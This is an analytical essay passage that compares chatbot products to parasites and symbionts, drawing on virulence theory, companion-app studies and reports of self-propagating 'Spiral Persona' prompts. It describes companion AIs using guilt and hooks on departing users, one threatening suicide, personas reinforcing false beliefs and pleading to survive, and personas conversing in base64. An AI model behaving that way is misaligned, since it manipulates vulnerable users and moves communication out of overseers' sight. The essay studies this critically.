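Finally, a company needs results for the worst-affected users as well as the average. The losses in China fell mainly on the roughly 80% of AI users who appeared to be having it do their homework, while those who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who turn to companions for emotional support. Researchers can easily lose contact with the users they most need to hear from. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the most intensive users were less likely to answer the second time. If a product harms 2% of its users, a test on a thousand people will include only about 20 of them, and fewer will remain at the end if some quit.

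## Virulence: how much harm pays

Until the 1980s, the conventional wisdom among biologists was that every parasite would grow milder over time until it did no harm, according to *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (Visher, Evensen and colleagues, 2021). One might expect something similar of chatbots, because a chatbot that makes people's lives worse should lose them as users, and this churn would protect users without anyone's help.

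Malaria does not fit well with the view that parasites evolve to become mild, since it has infected people for millennia and still kills them. That view also includes what a parasite loses by harming its host but leaves out what it gains. A parasite that multiplies faster usually makes its host sicker, but it also produces more copies for a mosquito or a cough to spread. A harsher strain may therefore replace a mild one that spreads more slowly. In the early 1980s Roy Anderson and Robert May, and separately Paul Ewald, proposed that natural selection balances these gains against the loss of the host. Under some conditions, that balance favours a great deal of harm.

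### The trade-off

Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, explain the idea with a standard formula from the study of epidemics:

R0 = βS / (μ + γ + ν)

R0 is the number of new infections that one infected host causes over the course of its infection. The numerator is the number it causes per day, where β is the transmission rate and S is the density of hosts that can still catch the disease. The denominator adds the rates at which infections end because the host dies of something else (μ), recovers (γ) or dies of the infection (ν). If the combined rate is 20% a day, infections last five days on average. Modellers call ν the virulence, though it counts only deaths and not other harm.

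A parasite would do best with a high transmission rate (β) and no virulence (ν = 0). Under the theory's assumptions it cannot have both, because the growth that gets it into new hosts also kills the old one. The level of virulence that selection favors therefore depends on how steeply transmission rises with virulence. If recovery and unrelated deaths end infections at 10% a day, a strain that kills at 10% a day has infections that last five days on average, while one that kills at 40% has infections that last two. If transmission rises in proportion to virulence, the harsher strain infects four times as many hosts per day for two-fifths of the time, or 1.6 times as many in total. An even harsher strain would infect more still, so virulence should rise to the maximum that the parasite's biology allows.

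The result changes if the benefit saturates, meaning each further increase in virulence adds less to transmission than the last. An intermediate level of virulence then spreads best. If transmission rises with the square root of virulence, the harsher strain infects only twice as many hosts per day for two-fifths as long, so it infects 20% fewer overall. A strain that kills at only 2.5% a day also infects 20% fewer than the one that kills at 10%, because it spreads too slowly.

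In this square-root case, the best virulence equals μ + γ, the rate at which infections would end anyway. A parasite loses little by killing a host that would soon have died or recovered, so the theory generally predicts more virulent parasites in short-lived hosts.

R0 doesn't measure how fast a disease spreads, which matters early in an epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch it. Visher and colleagues compare a strain that infects one person a day for two days with a strain that infects 0.8 people a day for five days. The slower strain causes four infections instead of two, so it wins in the long run, when new hosts are scarce. But it takes two and a half days to cause its first two infections, while the faster strain takes two. The faster strain can therefore spread faster while new hosts are plentiful, even if its speed comes from making people sicker. An outbreak grows at the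 rate βS − (μ + γ + ν), so a large S magnifies the gains from transmission but not the losses from death.

In *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics*, Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues (2013) grew a virus that often lies dormant in *E. coli* alongside a mutant that mostly kills the bacteria. The mutant did much better at first, then declined relative to the original virus as uninfected bacteria ran out. When many people in a market have never tried a chatbot, a company may likewise gain more from signing them up quickly than from keeping them.

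### A subscription example

The same arithmetic applies to a company that charges by the month. The figures that follow are invented and serve only to illustrate the reasoning. Let a stand for the degree of exploitation, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the company could manage). Each user brings in 10 + 10√a dollars a month, so exploitation pays, but with diminishing returns. The share of users who leave each month is c0 + k·a, where c0 is the share who would leave anyway and k measures how strongly exploitation drives people away. Since the average stay in months is 1 divided by monthly churn, the average user's lifetime value to the company is

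V = (10 + 10√a) / (c0 + k·a)

This has the same form as R0, with income in place of transmission and churn in place of the end of an infection.

Some exploitation can be profitable even though it drives users away. Suppose that c0 and k are both 0.05. Without exploitation, the average user pays $10 a month for 20 months, or $200. At a = 0.17, she pays about $14 a month for 17 months, or $241, which is the most the company can earn from her at any value of a. With full exploitation, she pays $20 a month but stays only ten months, so the company again earns $200.

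The company does best at the point where one more small step would raise income and churn by the same percentage. For these curves that happens when a + 2√a = c0/k, which gives the rule

√a* = √(1 + c0/k) − 1

where a* is the most profitable degree of exploitation. Only the ratio of c0 to k matters.

| Case | c0 | k | Most profitable a | Lifetime value there | Lifetime value at a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
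| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | $241 | $200 |
| Users react half as strongly | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.54 | $273 | $200 |
| Twice as many leave anyway | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.54 | $137 | $100 |
| Lock-in halves both | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.17 | $483 | $400 |

A company can lower k by making the same harm harder to notice. Vaccines that relieve symptoms without stopping transmission can favour harsher parasites for a similar reason. A high c0 has the same effect as a low k because the company has less future income to lose. For example, people who use an app to prepare for an exam will leave afterwards however well the company treats them. A company that badly needs money this year is in a similar position because it gives little weight to fees it might lose later.

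If lock-in, such as the tedium of moving chat history to another product, halves both c0 and k, the most profitable degree of exploitation does not change. But the average user then stays for 34 months instead of 17, so she is exploited to the same degree for twice as long. Lock-in that mainly stops dissatisfied users from leaving would lower k more than c0, which would raise the most profitable degree of exploitation.

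Much of this depends on the square root, whose curve starts off so steep that a little exploitation always raises earnings in this example. If income instead rose in a straight line from $10 to $15 a month, with c0 and k both 0.05, full exploitation would earn $150 per user and the company would earn the most with none. If the line rose to $30, full exploitation would earn $300, more than any lower level. Diminishing returns are plausible for at least one trait, since people in Kirk and colleagues' trials found a moderately warm chatbot more engaging than the warmest one.

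Exploitation may also make users stay longer. A companion app may keep a lonely man as a user for longer by discouraging him from seeing his friends, which makes k negative. Income and the length of his stay then rise together, and the formula sets no limit on the harm.

### Rabbits, finches and trout

The textbook case of the trade-off began in Australia in December 1950, when the myxoma virus spread from trial sites in the Murray Valley. Scientists had released it to control European rabbits, an introduced pest. The original strain killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, usually within 12 days, and the epidemic killed at least tens of millions in a few months. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly milder strains took over within two years, even though people were still releasing highly virulent virus. The milder strains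 killed 90–99% of infected rabbits, but more slowly, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus from the rabbits' skin.

Frank Fenner and his colleagues tracked the change by infecting laboratory rabbits, usually five or six, with each strain from the field. They sorted the strains into five grades by how many rabbits died and how quickly. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* reports that the middle grade, which killed 70–95% of rabbits, was the most common for about 30 years. In mosquito experiments, the next grade down (50–70%) spread best. The harshest strain spread less well because it killed rabbits too soon, and the mildest because the rabbits' immune systems quickly controlled it. Wild rabbits were evolving resistance, which probably explains why harsher strains did better in the field than in these experiments.

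The virus therefore settled at an intermediate level of virulence, which was optimal for the virus but still killed most of the laboratory rabbits it infected.

Anderson and May used these data for their analysis, which treated every strain as equally transmissible. Mackinnon, Gandon and Read (2008), in *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination*, point out that the more virulent strains therefore gained because rabbits that survived them took longer to recover, not because they spread faster. This is closer to the companion app that holds on to a lonely man than to one that wins new customers. Later work that included differences in transmission also found that an intermediate level of virulence was best for the virus.

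Some strains of myxoma virus later became more virulent again as wild rabbits became more resistant. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, infected laboratory rabbits with strains collected in 2012, and three of the first five strains killed every rabbit infected with them. Some strains from the 1990s had killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original virus did. If users learn to see through flattery, companies might similarly look for something stronger or subtler.

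In *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* (2020), Bonneaud, Tardy and colleagues tested the trade-off with a bacterium that causes severe conjunctivitis in house finches. They used 55 isolates (samples of the bacterium from different infected birds) that had been collected over 20 years and varied greatly in severity. They caught finches in Arizona, where the disease had never arrived, so the birds had not evolved resistance. They infected 59 of them and caged each with an uninfected companion.

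Over the next five weeks the researchers measured the swelling of the infected birds' eyes from photographs and regularly tested the companions for the bacterium. They counted an infected bird as dead once it stopped trying to avoid a hand, since such a blind and listless bird would probably not survive in the wild. They scored each isolate by multiplying the time to this "death" by the speed of transmission. In the 47 birds with usable results, isolates that caused more swelling reached the companion sooner, but those that caused intermediate swelling scored highest, even when the researchers left out the two most successful isolates. However, they tested almost every isolate in only one bird and had to assume how long the milder infections would have lasted.

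The number of bacteria in a bird had little to do with how fast it infected its companion. The bacterium spreads in discharge from inflamed eyes, so the symptoms themselves appear to cause the spread. With AI, too, it matters whether the harm itself produces the benefit. If harm is a by-product of something users value, such as a friendly manner, engineers can try to remove the harm and keep the friendliness. But if a company earns more because its users have become dependent, removing that dependence costs it money.

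Other tests of the theory have given mixed results. Visher and colleagues list seven host-parasite pairs in which intermediate virulence seems to do best, including HIV and malaria in humans. But Cressler and colleagues call direct demonstrations of the trade-off "surprisingly uncommon", partly because experiments seldom measure the rates of death, transmission and recovery that appear in the formula. They also found conflicting results on the prediction about short-lived hosts. Parasites evolved to be more harmful in several experiments that shortened hosts' lives, but less harmful in one that repeatedly replaced 80% of the hosts. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* (Turner, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) also describes the support as mixed.

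How much a parasite loses by killing its host is especially hard to measure. Mackinnon and colleagues found that more virulent strains of mouse malaria infected more mosquitoes and caused longer infections. In one experiment, mice that died produced fewer of the parasite's transmissible forms than mice that lived, but a similar experiment did not reproduce this result. In humans, probably fewer than one malaria infection in a hundred is fatal. The researchers note that even a small risk of losing the host could limit virulence if extra virulence brought little extra transmission. By the same reasoning, a slight rise in the rate at which users leave could restrain a company that had little to gain from exploiting them.

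Natural selection seems to have set no limit on how deadly a virus of rainbow trout could become. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* (Wargo, Kurath and colleagues, 2021) compared a strain that killed 85% of fish with one that killed 30%, and a second pair that differed less. The deadlier strains had the advantage overall because surviving fish took longer to clear them. The deaths did little to reduce the virus's spread, since fish released most of it in the first few days and generally did not start dying until about day five. Milder strains gained the advantage only when the researchers added culling to a mathematical model of a trout farm. A company that collects a year's fees in advance is in a similar position, because it already has the money when a harmed user leaves.

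Ben‐Ami (2017), in *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer*, found nearly the opposite in 938 infected water fleas. Their parasite releases its spores only when the host dies. Infections that killed at an intermediate age produced many spores, but those that killed latest produced even more, which should favour milder parasites. We therefore cannot use the theory to predict how harmful a particular parasite or product will become until someone measures the curves.

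### When users say goodbye

Some of the first measurements of this kind for AI come from companion apps. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how the apps respond when someone tries to leave. In three collections of conversations, users said goodbye before logging off in 11% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used guilt, a hook or some other pressure to keep the user there. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support well-being, never did this, so a companion app can evidently operate without such pressure. It is unclear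 whether anyone at the other companies designed these replies or whether the models learned them in training.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to talk with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send it a farewell. The companion answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, imagined using the app, and rated how strongly they intended to stop using it on a 100-point scale.

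| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Further messages from the user | Seconds the user stayed | Intention to leave the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says that it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |

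Every manipulative reply kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. The hint worked best and produced the paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement, although this amounts to three or four extra messages. People stayed out of curiosity after the hint, and often out of anger after the other replies, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and about three-quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving.

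Neediness, demands and the pretended grab fit the trade-off fairly well, because all three kept people longer and also raised their intention to leave the app. The hint does not fit, because it kept people longest and had no detectable effect on that intention. Its k in the subscription example would be close to zero. The complaint about leaving so soon had no clear effect on intention to leave either. That intention rose with how manipulative people judged a reply to be, so churn would probably eliminate the clumsy tactics but not the hint, which works best.

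Visher and colleagues expect something similar from diseases new to humans, which are poorly adapted to us and so may have mutations available that improve transmission with no drawback. The trade-off begins to restrain such a disease only when it has used these up. Companion apps are also new, and their makers may still be finding tactics that keep users without annoying them.

The experiments compared different kinds of manipulation, not increasing amounts of one kind, so they cannot show whether engagement levels off or where profit would peak. They measured minutes and messages, which bring in advertising revenue on some apps but don't necessarily lead anyone to subscribe. The people who rated their intention to leave had read only one short exchange from an imaginary app. The plain goodbye in that experiment was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have hidden a slight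 negative reaction to the hint. Users may also be curious about a hint the first time but only irritated by it after many repetitions.

Two other studies show that similar tactics occur in commercial apps and in long relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had had romantic relationships with AI companions. Most shared parts of their chats. Some companions coaxed users to keep talking or claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so it cannot show how common this is. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) links such behaviour to revenue. In Replika, the companion appears behind the subscription screen and expresses pleasure when the user buys things for it. Another app, Linky, sends dozens of notifications a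 day, and turning them off involves at least four settings.

Few figures exist on how many people leave. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, about a year after the first, 108 no longer used chatbots, or a little over 2% a month. But nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer, and those who had lost interest in chatbots may have been less likely to reply. Some respondents who still used chatbots may also have left Character.AI for a rival. The figure also doesn't show why people stopped.

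A company could learn much more from an A/B test that randomly assigns users to several strengths of the same tactic, including none, and tracks their payments and departures for a year. The group without the tactic would give c0, the differences in churn between groups would give k, and the payments would show whether income levels off. The company could then see whether its profit peaks at a moderate level of manipulation or keeps rising.

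## Transmission: keeping users and reaching new ones

The subscription example included only revenue from a company's existing users. Products also grow by reaching new users, and biologists have long argued that how a symbiont reaches new hosts affects how much it harms them.

A symbiont that passes only from parent to offspring spreads only as fast as its hosts multiply. Suppose that infected animals leave 10% fewer surviving young than uninfected ones, and that all their young inherit the infection. After 20 generations, the ratio of infected to uninfected animals falls to 12% of its starting value. If the symbiont instead helps its hosts leave 10% more young, the ratio rises nearly sevenfold. Any mutation that makes the host healthier therefore helps the symbiont too. Biologists call this partner fidelity feedback, in which a helper benefits from the help it gives because it prospers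 only when its partner does.

A symbiont that can also infect strangers may spread even while harming its hosts. In a population of steady size, an uninfected animal leaves one surviving offspring on average. If each infected animal leaves 0.9 infected offspring but also infects 0.2 strangers, the infection grows by 10% a generation. A more harmful variant, whose hosts leave only 0.8 infected offspring but infect 0.4 strangers, grows by 20%.

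Goodman and Ewald (2021), in *The evolution of barriers to exploitation*, argue that a symbiont that loses the ability to infect strangers will probably never regain it, because many more mutations can break that ability than restore it. Selection then removes traits that served only to reach strangers, since they have become a burden. Their examples are mitochondria, which release energy from food inside cells, and chloroplasts, which capture energy from light. Both descend from free-living bacteria, and as far as Goodman and Ewald know, neither has ever evolved into a parasite. No chatbot is confined in this way, since its maker can always look for new customers.

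### Experiments that changed the route

In 1991 James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested the theory with a virus that, like M13, infects *E. coli* without killing it. Variants that burdened the bacteria less took over when the virus could pass only to daughter cells, but more harmful variants did better when it could also infect new bacteria. According to Shapiro and colleagues, earlier work with such viruses showed that those carrying genes for antibiotic resistance could evolve to benefit their bacteria more.

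Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, did a similar experiment with algae that live inside jellyfish. They passed some algae only from parent jellyfish to offspring and let others spread infectiously. The infectious algae came to multiply faster inside the jellyfish and leave them at a higher rate, and their hosts grew and reproduced less. In nature, though, most such algae enter their hosts from the seawater and still benefit them. Sachs and Wilcox also found a trade-off between the harm the algae did and the algae's success, which may keep the wild partnership stable.

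Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, found that bacteria living inside amoebae also became more infectious and more virulent when they had to reach a new amoeba to survive.

The M13 experiment came out differently. At each round of regrowth, Shapiro and colleagues added bacteria that had never met the virus to some of the cultures, making up about 1% of the bacteria in one group of cultures and about half in another. In both groups, the infected bacteria improved their growth more than bacteria that had evolved without any virus, which suggests that infecting new hosts doesn't always favour harm. But the bacteria were evolving too, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in them rather than in the virus. The comparison with cultures that received no newcomers, where the virus spread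 only by inheritance, is also weak, because by the end the researchers could recover the virus from only three of those 18 cultures.

### When infecting strangers rewards help

*The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* (Shapiro and Turner, 2014) lists three ways in which a more helpful symbiont might also infect more unrelated hosts. The same genes may control both traits. Hosts may admit helpful symbionts more readily. Or a symbiont may feed on its host's toxic waste, so that eating more gives it more offspring and makes its host healthier. The bobtail squid, which takes up glowing bacteria from the sea, may be an example of the first or the second, since dimmer bacteria are worse at colonising it.

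In their model, the strength of selection for giving the host a little more benefit comes to

p(1 − S − I) + β′S

where S and I are the densities of uninfected and infected hosts, as fractions of the number that the environment can support, and p is the chance that a host's offspring inherit the symbiont. The first term is the reward through inheritance: a healthier host has more infected young, as long as there is room for them. The second is the reward through strangers. β′ measures how much the rate of infecting strangers rises when the symbiont gives its host more benefit.

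If helping the host uses energy the symbiont needs to spread, β′ is negative, and a large supply of uninfected hosts weakens selection for help. If hosts prefer helpful symbionts, β′ is positive, and the same supply strengthens it. Vertical transmission can then hinder selection for help, because more hosts already have a symbiont, so S falls and attracting new hosts brings a smaller reward. Shapiro and Turner suggest that this is why many partnerships in which hosts choose their symbionts have no vertical transmission. Symbionts that use both routes can also be helpful. *Mutualism in disguise* describes a mosquito parasite that spreads both ways and has traits that promote egg production.

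There is another reason to doubt that the route matters in itself. Inherited symbionts usually share their host with close relatives, while symbionts that arrive from outside often share it with unrelated competitors. A symbiont that spends resources on the host then bears the whole cost, while its competitors enjoy much of the benefit. Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, built a model to separate this effect from the shared interests of host and symbiont. The share of its resources that a symbiont should spend on its host settles at

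x* = A / (A + λ(k − 1)), with A = s + f(1 − λ)

Here λ is the fraction of hosts that get their symbionts from strangers, k is the number of symbionts that start each infection, and s and f measure how steeply the host's survival and fertility rise with help. If s and f are both 1 and every host gets its symbionts from strangers (λ = 1), x* is only 10% when ten symbionts start each infection. It rises to 100% when one symbiont does, the same as when every host inherits its symbionts.

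Relatedness mattered more than the route under most conditions in this model. The route had the larger effect only when more than three-quarters of transmission was horizontal and help raised the host's fertility over four times as steeply as its survival. But the model assumes that symbionts on both routes benefit when the host lives longer, and it leaves out the possibility that harming the host increases transmission, as the finches' inflamed eyes appear to do. It therefore shows only that horizontal spread does not always favour harm.

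AI products may face a similar conflict when they share a user. Suppose four apps compete for a woman's time, and one suggests at midnight that she go to bed. That app loses the rest of the session, while all four benefit if she is rested and can keep paying for them.

### How AI products find users

In both models, a transmission route favours help if helpful symbionts do better on it. To apply this to a chatbot, we need to know whether the next user arrives because the last one benefited.

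A product's growth, like the infection's, depends on the share of users who stay and the number of new users who arrive for each existing one. A chatbot that keeps 95% of its users each month and gains five new ones per hundred stays the same size. One that keeps 90% and gains 15 per hundred grows by 5% a month, although it loses users twice as fast. Whether this growth favors a worse product depends on where the 15 new users come from.

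| Route | What the spread depends on | Must the user have benefited? |
|---|---|---|
| Retained users | The user comes back | Partly |
| Recommendations | The user believes that the product helped | Partly |
| Advertising | The company can pay for it | No |
| Default installation | A device maker or employer picks the product | No |
| Viral content | People find the output worth passing on | No |

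Retention is the closest counterpart to inheritance, but it is less closely tied to benefiting the user than inheritance is to benefiting the host. A companion app can keep a user by hinting that it has one more thing to say, but a parasite can't use curiosity to make its host have more young.

Recommendations most resemble Shapiro and Turner's exception, because a product reaches new users by having helped existing ones. This probably works best when the help is visible, as when a colleague sees that a chatbot has repaired a broken spreadsheet. The link between help and recommendation is weaker for flattery, since someone who has just been told she was right about her sister may recommend the chatbot warmly even if it didn't help her. A referral bonus weakens the link further by paying for the recommendation whether or not the product helped.

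Advertising can favor companies that exploit their users, rather than just ignoring whether users benefit. In the subscription example, the most profitable degree of exploitation raised a user's lifetime value from $200 to $241. With the extra money from harming existing users, the exploiting company could spend up to $41 more than an honest rival on attracting each new user, and could outbid it for the same advertisement.

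When an AI tool is installed by default, someone other than the user chooses it. An employer that is affected by the results may check that the tool helps its staff. A phone maker that charges for space on its home screen has less reason to check, though complaints may eventually reach it.

The spread of viral content depends least on whether the user benefits. A screenshot of a chatbot solving a hard problem may spread widely, but so may one of a chatbot declaring its love, and the person who posted it may not have benefited in either case. Harm to the user can even help a post spread if it makes a better story.

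As a company runs out of new people to reach, it gains less from recruiting users quickly and then losing them, and less from having a product that users recommend to their friends.

### Personas that travel as text

In 2025, unusual chatbot personas seemed to be spreading through their users' posts. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, went through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She describes what she calls Spiral Personas, which claimed to be conscious, wrote at length about spirals and recursion, and persuaded their users to help "awaken" more such personas.

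Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. Nearly all the cases began with GPT-4o, and she suspects the cause was an update that OpenAI released on March 27. In a typical case, a user reported having awakened an AI, posted a manifesto on its behalf, and gradually stopped posting about anything else. Many pairs of user and persona went on to write "seeds", short prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", longer files that preserve a particular persona so it can reappear later, sometimes on another company's model. Some set up forums or websites. Many of the manifestos were written with the stated aim of getting into the training data of future models.

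She tried a few of the seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the right sort of persona. This is some evidence that the text itself carries the pattern, although a model will play almost any character a prompt describes.

Lopez reports outcomes that ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. She judges most of the relationships parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, including users' inflated ideas of their own importance. When a reader questioned the term, she replied that she had tried to write that most cases were harmless but could not honestly do so.

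Lopez's method cannot show how common the harm is, because she found people through what they had posted. Her sample leaves out anyone who talks to a Spiral Persona and tells nobody, so it overrepresents personas that get their users to post, which is the trait whose success she wants to explain. It also has no comparison group. She names heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but these might partly predict who writes about such things on Reddit. Her evidence on timing is better, since a change in what people post can reveal a real event even if most users never post.

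### A ranking of routes by harm

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) explores what the comparison with parasites would predict. It argues that the pattern of text replicates, in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A kind persona therefore does not prove safety. If a persona sincerely pleads to survive and readers respond by copying its text, selection will favour the pleading whether or not the copying benefits the readers.

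The essay then ranks the routes by how much harm to the user each can tolerate:

- **A private relationship** should favour the mildest patterns, because the user has to keep coming back. The essay warns that a persona might still take as much devotion as possible without quite preventing its user from functioning.
- **Public posting** can tolerate more harm, since the user only has to be well enough to post. A visible breakdown makes someone a less convincing advocate but may draw more attention.
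- **Training data** can tolerate the most. Once a manifesto is online, a developer may collect it for the next model, whatever has happened to the person who uploaded it.

Transmission can also run from one AI to another. This route involves no human host, so nothing about it selects against harming people. The essay leaves open whether harm would follow. Lopez did find personas conversing in base64, an encoding most people cannot read without a tool.

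This ranking leaves out half of the trade-off. In the theory of virulence, a parasite evolves to be more harmful when harm increases its transmission, and it is not enough that harm doesn't reduce it. Ruining the uploader does not help a manifesto in a training set spread. Public posting links harm to transmission more directly, because the same posting that makes more copies also takes up the user's evenings and sometimes loses her friends. The ranking may also understate the danger of the private route, since the manipulative farewells on companion apps all came from private relationships.

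The essay makes four predictions. Distinct variants should appear, each adapted to a different route or audience. Traits that help a pattern spread, such as advocacy for AI rights, should persist, while arbitrary ones such as spirals should drift. If companies suppress these personas, subtler versions should appear within months. Harm should split into two groups, with many quiet cases that do little damage, some severe ones, and fewer in between.

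It also lists ways the comparison could fail. Text recombines freely, so a variant may not hold together as a biological strain does. Models can reason about what will spread, whereas a virus depends on mutations. Companies replace models every few months, which may wipe out patterns that depend on a particular model. People also control training and the platforms, so they can change the environment where the patterns compete.

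### Did distinct variants appear?

The first prediction came with a test. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in behaviour, style and audience in late 2026, that would count against strong selection.

So far the belief looks fairly uniform. *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) still describes a single near-religious belief about AI consciousness and rights, and gives Lopez's count of about 10,000 cases in 2025 on Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X. The spirals have lasted, which also counts a little against the second prediction, although journalists may keep using a name after the symbols have changed.

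The routes do not seem to have separated either. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) relays a report in The Verge that many of the accounts drew little or no response, and that some believers seemed to be writing more for future training data than for people. The essay itself says that personas using several routes at once would count against the comparison.

The best candidate for a new variant comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened at the end of January 2026 and that humans can only watch. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes how agents there seemed to create a religion called Crustafarianism, which uses lobster imagery instead of spirals and apparently spreads by a different route. But there is no sign that it descends from the Spiral Personas, and people set up and instruct these agents, so it may owe much to the owners' sense of humour.

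The prediction has therefore done poorly, though this is not a strong test. The essay said change would be slower if the phenomenon stayed small, which it apparently did. The news reports also rely heavily on Lopez's work from 2025, and a count made then could not show a later split.

### Altruism or ordinary optimisation

One reader of Lopez's essay objected that the behaviour can be explained without a parasite. If people believe that a conscious being is trapped in a chatbot and asking for help, it is natural for them to post its messages. If they are mistaken, this is misguided altruism. The reader compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a strange text that makes its hosts build churches, without mentioning that Christians think it is true.

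Lopez answered that people's motives don't determine whether the relationship is parasitic, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel wonderful. She is right under the definition of parasitism used here, which counts only gains and losses. But the critic is right that predicting what will spread requires explaining why people choose to pass it on. If they act out of compassion, personas that appear to suffer should spread well, and explaining to people how a prompt produces such a persona might limit the spread more than filtering for spirals would.

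A reader of *Persona Parasitology* raised a different objection, that a model trained to please people could learn to produce vague spiritual writing without any pattern of text evolving. Such writing is common in training data, and some users respond to it intensely. On this view, the seeds and spores are incidental, and new cases largely stopped once GPT-4o was gone. Another reader argued that selection may matter little because AI can improve its messages directly. The essay's author tentatively replied that selection would still matter a great deal, as it has in human culture, where people kept useful food-preparation tricks without knowing why they worked.

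If the pattern of text is what replicates, it should survive a move to another model, whereas a pattern produced by GPT-4o's training should fade with GPT-4o. Lopez saw a marked decline after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, and she reports that activity stayed lower even though the company restored the model within days. But some of the seeds worked on GPT-5, users deliberately carried personas to other companies' models, and she found new cases that had started after the withdrawal. Most likely, training made these personas easy to set off, and copying kept some of them going afterwards. Since most cases began with one model, changing how that model was trained would probably have prevented more harm than searching for the text.

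## Partner choice, sanctions and why mutualisms break down

Soybeans and clover get much of their nitrogen from soil bacteria called rhizobia, which live in root swellings called nodules. Each seedling picks up its rhizobia from the soil instead of inheriting them, typically several unrelated strains at once. Under those conditions, selection for helping the host should be weak. Turning nitrogen gas into a form that plants can use also takes energy that a bacterium could put into multiplying, yet many rhizobia do it.

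Biologists have three main explanations for why partnerships last, and they differ in how much the host must detect about its partners. With partner choice, a host selects or stays with better partners and leaves worse ones, so it must tell them apart. With sanctions, a host penalises a partner that delivers too little, so it must detect how much the partner delivers. Partner fidelity feedback favours helpful symbionts when hosts pass them to their young. This reward is automatic, so the host does not have to detect anything.

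*Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* separates partner choice from sanctions by timing. A legume chooses a partner by forming more nodules with one strain than with another, and it imposes a sanction if it later sends less sugar to an unproductive nodule.

Someone who compares reviews before subscribing to an AI service is choosing a partner, and someone who gives a bad answer a thumbs-down is imposing a very small sanction. Partner fidelity feedback is possible too. If an AI company charges a small business for each employee who uses its tool, the company earns more when the business grows, even if nobody evaluates the tool.

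### Soybeans and idle bacteria

In 2003 Toby Kiers, Robert Rousseau, Stuart West and Ford Denison tested whether soybeans impose sanctions. They used a single helpful strain of bacteria and stopped some of the bacteria from working, because a helpful strain and a useless one would have differed in many other ways. To do this, they replaced the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained almost no nitrogen, which cut the bacteria's output to about 1% of normal. They treated whole plants, one half of a divided root system, and single nodules this way, and gave the controls ordinary air.

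The idle bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half, although they were saving energy and should have multiplied faster if the plants had treated all nodules alike. The best evidence that the plants discriminate comes from the divided-root and single-nodule experiments, where the same plant housed working and idle bacteria at once and the nodules with working bacteria grew heavier. The plants probably sanction idle bacteria by restricting their oxygen, since less oxygen was entering the idle nodules within two days and the plant controls the barrier that lets it in.

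The bacteria probably did not run short of nitrogen for their own growth. The researchers estimated that even 1% of the normal nitrogen output would have let them quadruple during the ten days of the single-nodule experiment.

A host can fairly easily detect a partner that delivers almost nothing, but a strain that does 80% of the work might escape. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* that sanctions must respond even to small differences if a partner could gain by cooperating slightly less. Kiers, Rousseau and Denison report in *Measured sanctions* that legumes punish rhizobia according to how much the bacteria cooperate.

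Useless rhizobia persist even though legumes sanction them. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* suggests that some escape by sharing a nodule with better strains. Such mixed nodules are common in wild lupines, and a plant that feeds or cuts off a whole nodule treats the good and bad strains in it much the same. Some rhizobia may also alter the plant's metabolism chemically, so that they prosper whether or not they help it. Flattery can similarly raise a chatbot's ratings whether or not the chatbot helps its users.

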